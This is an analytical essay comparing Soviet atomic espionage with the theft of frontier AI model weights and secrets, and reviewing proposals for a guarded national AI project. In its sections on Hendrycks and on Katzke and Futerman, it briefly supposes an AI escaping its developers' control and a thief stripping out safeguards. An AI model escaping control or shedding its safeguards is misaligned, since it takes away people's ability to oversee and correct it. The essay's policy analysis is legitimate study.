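Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, said that nobody knows a reliable way to prevent this kind of theft once a model is connected to the internet. He contrasted models with cryptographic keys. After decades of trial and error, people know that they can use a key 100 million times without giving it away.

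The history of the bomb has no close equivalent to this. The nearest was collecting radioactive debris from a rival's test. In 1949, American analysts could tell from the debris that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb, but they could not have used it to build one. The United States also didn't have to fund the Manhattan Project by selling its product to the public.

Distillation undermines Carl Shulman's suggestion that a firm could protect its brain emulations by selling only their output. The software itself might stay safe, but if the firm sold enough output, rivals could use it to train something similar.

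Distillation makes spying less important, because a rival can buy some of what a spy could steal, and it also shortens a lead. But a rival can copy only the abilities that its questions bring out, and the model's owner can block customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Distillation also can't copy an unreleased model, and a spy inside the company would be much more useful for getting at one.

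### Companies, customers and hidden progress

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed other differences between AI and early nuclear technology. They were writing about international control, but most of the differences also affect spying.

Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades. This probably makes theft easier, because companies have less experience than governments in dealing with foreign intelligence services, and a thief can choose between several companies with similar models. Information leaked from several Manhattan Project sites, but a rival had only one project to steal from. If each of four leading AI companies had a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, there would be a 59% chance of at least one theft.

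The second difference is that researchers publish much more about AI than the United States did about the bomb, which leaves less to steal. The gap has narrowed since 2021. The passages that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment contain the kind of information that many AI researchers used to publish.

AI also has far more economic uses than atomic energy had in the 1940s. Companies want as many customers as possible to use their models, and each new product or partner gives spies another possible way in. Civilian use of nuclear technology helped A. Q. Khan, who learned much of what he took to Pakistan at a civilian nuclear plant in the Netherlands. Security there was not very strict because the country had no nuclear weapons to protect.

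Wide economic use could make a stolen model less decisive. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies with many applications, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. A country's ability to put them to use often matters most, and that ability can't be stolen. The argument applies less well to a model that can be used immediately for a narrow purpose, such as breaking into computer networks.

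A government would also find it harder to tell when its AI lead had ended. In 1949, paper filters on American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the Soviet test. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw further intelligence. A rival running a stolen model in an ordinary data centre would leave no such trace. The government could go on planning as if it were years ahead, or suspect a theft that had never happened.

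Extra nuclear weapons add little to a country's power once it can reliably strike back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious equivalent point for AI. A single theft should therefore do less lasting damage to an AI leader. Even an old bomb design was very useful to the Soviet Union, because it could deter an attack with weapons worse than America's. A country with a year-old AI model might still be at a serious disadvantage. That would give it a reason to keep stealing, and an agent who could copy every new model would be far more valuable than one who copied only one.

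Finally, Zaidi and Dafoe expected accidents with AI to be harder to prevent because an AI system, unlike a bomb, can adapt in complicated ways. Soviet physicists understood what a copy of the American bomb would do, but someone who stole a model's weights might not get the developer's monitoring software or its records of how the model had misbehaved in tests. The thief might also remove inconvenient safeguards, making the theft still more dangerous for everyone, including the thief.

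### What one case can support

Even if AI were much more like the bomb, the history would still be only one case. Suppose we began with no idea how often a determined intelligence service steals a project's main secrets, and treated every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing one attempt succeed, our 95% range for the rate would still run from 16% to 99%. The case is also a biased sample, since AI writers discuss the Manhattan Project's spies partly because they were so successful.

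Counting Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass separately doesn't help much. Each made his own decisions, but all three worked at the same laboratory under the same security rules and spied for a country that was then an American ally. A change in any of these conditions could have affected all of them.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that a single large shock could have changed how the whole episode turned out, and they recommend studying the decisions people made, and why, rather than relying mainly on the outcome. This is good advice for studying the spies too. The 49-month lead is an outcome that depended on the German invasion, Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima and a lucky find of uranium in Neustadt, so it is a poor forecast of how long an AI lead would last. We can learn more from decisions such as the American one to accept Britain's word that Fuchs was loyal.

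### Where the comparison fits well

The comparison fits best on insiders. Tschirhart and Stockton call the people inside a secure project its leakiest part, which was true of Los Alamos. But AI companies have one advantage over Los Alamos. Fuchs had to work with the bomb design to do his job, while most work at an AI company, according to Nevo, does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model. A company could therefore deny most of its staff access to the weights without stopping their research, though it would be much harder to keep the ideas from them.

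The Manhattan Project and AI development both turn an enormous investment into a few secrets that a spy could carry away. Los Alamos took only a small share of the Manhattan Project's budget, but it produced the design that the Soviet Union copied. An AI company may spend a fortune on chips, electricity and staff to produce a file of a few terabytes. That file is worth even more to a thief than the bomb design was, because it already contains the results of all that spending.

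People also still underestimate their rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers know more about each other than those of the 1940s did, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still surprised many Americans with how much it achieved at low cost. Intelligence agencies that judge a rival's progress by counting its chips could repeat the CIA's mistake of relying on estimates of Soviet uranium. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have usually been too high. An analyst who believed them could think a country had too few chips to train a model that good when it already had enough.

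## How did the comparison enter proposals for a guarded national AI project?

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong imagined a government funding an "AI Manhattan Project" and mentioned Soviet espionage once. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher predicted that the United States would run such a project by 2027 or 2028, largely because private companies could not keep the secrets. Within months an advisory body urged Congress to fund one. By then supporters of the project had stopped citing the Soviet spies, and its opponents revived the comparison.

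### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had fired him that April, by his account for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, and he launched an AI investment fund alongside the essays. He had seen OpenAI's security from the inside, but he also had a grievance against the company and a financial interest in AI.

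In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI secrets deserve the protection given to nuclear secrets, but that the labs guard them the way any start-up would. He worried more about algorithmic secrets than about the weights of 2024 models, because developers would use the secrets in every later model. Better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. A rival that missed *t* years of this progress would need 10^(*t*/2) times as much compute to keep up, which is 10 times after two years and 100 times after four. Aschenbrenner thought American chip controls had raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold, so stealing about one year's progress would offset the increase. This calculation assumes that the rival discovers nothing for itself.

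He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own, and the United States would lose a lead of a year or two, which he considered long enough for safety work.

Aschenbrenner thought companies could stop ordinary commercial spying if they tried, since some trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But a security specialist told him that China could probably steal the weights even after a crash security programme by the companies, if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the chance below 10% would take more or less a government project, which could vet staff intrusively and threaten leakers with prison. Companies also have little incentive to spend on security. A measure that slows one lab by 10% puts it at a disadvantage to its competitors, even though the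 country would be better off with slightly slower progress that was protected from theft.

*IV. The Project* predicted that the labs would "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the government and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. It called this a forecast, but also described it as the only sane option. It argued that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project" and that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs might well trigger it.

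### Atomic history without the atomic spies

Aschenbrenner's main atomic examples are Szilard's campaign for secrecy, Fermi's unpublished graphite result and Bohr's refusal to accept secrecy in physics. He took all three from Richard Rhodes's book, and they date from 1939 to 1941 and concern Germany. In his account, secrecy came "just in time".

Situational Awareness never mentions Fuchs, Hall or any other atomic spy. It illustrates what losing model weights would mean by asking readers to imagine the Nazis with an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos, although the Soviet Union did get the design of one. It even recommends a memoir by a GRU defector, but for its picture of how ruthless intelligence services are.

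The omission is strange, because the atomic spies are strong evidence for his complaint that clever people underrate espionage. But they also count against his remedy, since the bomb design leaked from Los Alamos even though it was a remote, guarded government laboratory.

His plan for allies has a similar problem. He suggests a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret 1943 pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their atomic work. Fuchs arrived a few months later, after Britain vouched for his loyalty. A coalition that included Britain, Japan, South Korea and the rest of NATO would have to rely on many more such assurances.

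The earlier writers probably had some indirect influence on Aschenbrenner, since he uses their vocabulary, including "intelligence explosion". But his essays on security and the national project don't cite Shulman and Armstrong, Ord or *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. He contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one, which resembles Ord's range of two months to two years, but Ord was measuring how long secrets took to leak. Aschenbrenner and Ord both relied on Rhodes, which is enough to explain most of what they share.

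### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote this in *The Manhattan Trap* as a sign that the idea was gaining ground in Washington, though they thought it had not yet changed policy much.

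The sentence borrows the Manhattan Project's speed and public money but doesn't mention guards or spies. It came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, which had made the idea much better known. The timing suggests that he probably influenced it, but people in Silicon Valley had been discussing such a project for years.

### What is the evidence that China is inside the labs?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) acknowledges its influences, crediting Aschenbrenner and citing the Commission. The Harris brothers, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the government could secure a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and lab researchers. They concluded that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated",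 where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

Much of their evidence comes from people they do not name:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the labs severely | An informed opinion, with no cases attached |
| Lab insiders said that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights | Actual theft, but with no named model or thief |
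| A former senior intelligence official said that China had obtained unpublished Google research, which then circulated among Chinese university students | A specific leak that outsiders cannot check |
| A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy its most valuable weights, and said they went unfixed for months | Theft was possible |
| Public cases include phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a stolen Microsoft cryptographic key and Linwei Ding's theft from Google | People linked to China try, and some succeed |

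Ding's case shows how little skill a thief might need, even at Google, which probably had better security than any other leading AI developer. According to the indictment quoted in Situational Awareness, he pasted Google's material into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them.

This is good evidence that the labs were vulnerable and that China was interested. It is weaker evidence that all of them harboured a Chinese source. If each of five leading labs had an 80% chance of harbouring one, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did. To be 95% sure about all five, we would need to be 99% sure about each. The chances would tend to be correlated for labs with the same weaknesses, so we would need somewhat less certainty about each lab, but still a lot.

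The claim could still be true. An American official who said in 1945 that Soviet agents were working at Los Alamos would have been right but unable to prove it.

Harris and Harris go further and advise assuming that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret in the American labs. That may be a prudent assumption for a security officer, but their own report gives a reason to doubt that it is true. The report credits DeepSeek with three techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek published these techniques, which amount to two years' progress on Aschenbrenner's scale.

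Their proposed project would need new data centres on remote sites, because they doubted that anyone could make existing ones secure enough. A special forces operator told them that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable part of a $2 billion data centre, and the centre's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. They favoured having the Department of Energy supervise the project while companies did much of the work, because most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run it day to day. They also wanted the project to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the start.

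Groves could hide the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, but everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much power to hide from China.

### Would China let the project finish?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that this visibility would be fatal to the plan, which depends on rivals waiting while the United States builds something that could dominate them. China would have reason to stop the project, they argue, because an AI that the Americans lost control of would endanger China, and one they kept control of would leave China at their mercy.

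Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could escalate its attacks. It could begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would come later, if at all. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would not remove the insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of these attacks to deter any attempt at a monopoly, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

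They also reject Aschenbrenner's standard of security. Keeping out a superpower could take years and would mean removing the many Chinese researchers in American labs, some of whom would take their skills to competitors abroad. They would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They think some spying is useful, because a state that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to attack an ordinary data centre by mistake.

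Harris and Harris, who had discussed these ideas with Hendrycks, reply that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same attacks. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks leaving the work to companies would be safe, but it doesn't show that the government could protect its own project.

The atomic precedents for sabotage are mixed. The Allies sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water, but the two sides were already at war. None of the known Soviet agents at Los Alamos seems to have tried to wreck the bomb, which Moscow wanted to copy. After the war, the United States let the Soviet project finish, although some generals wanted to stop it by force. A government that expected its rival's AI to disarm it completely would have a stronger motive for sabotage than any of these countries had, so the precedents are only mildly reassuring.

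### The Manhattan trap

People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that they undermine the case for racing.

The Soviet spies return to the argument here. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and build a dilemma on it. If rivals can spy on an American project, they may keep pace with it. If they can't, they may attack it. They see three ways out:

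- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might hide how far it had got, which they consider very unlikely.
- China might expect to win, but only in a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

The first half of the dilemma is more persuasive for stolen model weights than for stolen designs, because stolen designs did not let the Soviet Union keep pace.

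In their view, even the winner might regret the race, because an AI able to defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and whoever commanded it could overturn American democracy.

They conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two figures the wrong way round for the game they describe.) Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, and call the value of racing alone *w*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth *wp* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better when

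*p* > 1/(11 − *w*).

With *w* at 2, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. With *w* at 9, that chance must be more than 50%, and above 10 the state should race whatever it expects its rival to do. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about *w*. He believes that a state a few months behind might never catch up, which makes winning alone very attractive and a treaty too tempting to break. In *Situational Awareness* he proposes offering China a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that China has most reason to attack just before that point.

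Katzke and Futerman are right that someone who expects superintelligence to be all-powerful can't also treat losing control of it as a minor risk. The cooperation they hope for depends on each side being able to check that the other has stopped. They think this is feasible, but Harris and Harris reply that the devices needed to monitor chips are years away.

### Why was there no Manhattan Project for electricity?

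In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that the project is coming. He grants that AI will improve enormously and become essential to military power. But he argues that the same was true of electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet, and no government took over any of those whole industries to keep the technology from its enemies.

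Governments usually guard only the last few steps in making a military technology, though they control much more of the supply chain for nuclear weapons. Many countries have the electricity and jet engines that a B-2 bomber needs, but nobody can build one without the particular blueprints and engineers. Tabarrok expected military AI to work the same way, with a secret layer of data and software on top of a widely available model.

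This is a good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's confidence that a government project is inevitable, but a weaker reason to leave the models unguarded, because a model that can already find security flaws or do AI research needs little added to it. One reader similarly argued that both the model and the secret layer would need protection.

### What a guarded site can and can't do

Supporters of a national AI project can cite the Manhattan Project because it built a bomb quickly with public money and the United States kept its lead despite Soviet espionage. Opponents can point out that guarding the site did not stop Klaus Fuchs, who had access to the secrets because his job was to work on them.

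Aschenbrenner's best answer is that the group could be small, since he thought only dozens of people at a lab needed the key details of any one breakthrough. If Los Alamos had 3,000 staff, its four known spies made up one in 750. At that rate, the chance of at least one spy would be 33% in a team of 300 and 98% in a team of 3,000. These figures are illustrative, since Los Alamos was a single laboratory and may have had spies nobody has found. They suggest that keeping the group small would help a great deal, but that even a few hundred people would be a serious risk.

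Merging the labs could also make each spy more valuable, because someone who could steal only one company's methods might reach every company's in a merged project. Groves tried to prevent this by telling people only what they needed for their work, but the physicists at Los Alamos still talked freely with each other.

### Where things stood in late 2026

By December 2026 no government had publicly set up a project of the kind Aschenbrenner described. The closest in name was the American Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to use AI for scientific research. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the country as being in a race for "Super Intelligence" and the mission as uniting 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories.

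Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported in July that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission, which the Department of Energy leads. Harris and Harris had expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. American officials compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), but unlike the Manhattan Project, it is not organised for secrecy. Universities lead 168 of its first 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, and 342 institutions are taking part.

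*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, found that many of the technical ones were on track but most of the political ones were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used its emergency production powers for a national project. He had given 2027 or 2028 as the date, so he could still be right.

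China had taken some steps to guard AI secrets without a unified national project. Harris and Harris cite press reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, and that local officials called recruiters who tried to hire its staff away. These measures would make it harder for engineers to leave with secrets in their heads, but would not stop them from sending those secrets abroad.

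By then the comparison was attracting criticism. In September, Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. In October, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) wrote a Financial Times column rejecting the idea that AI was the new Manhattan Project.
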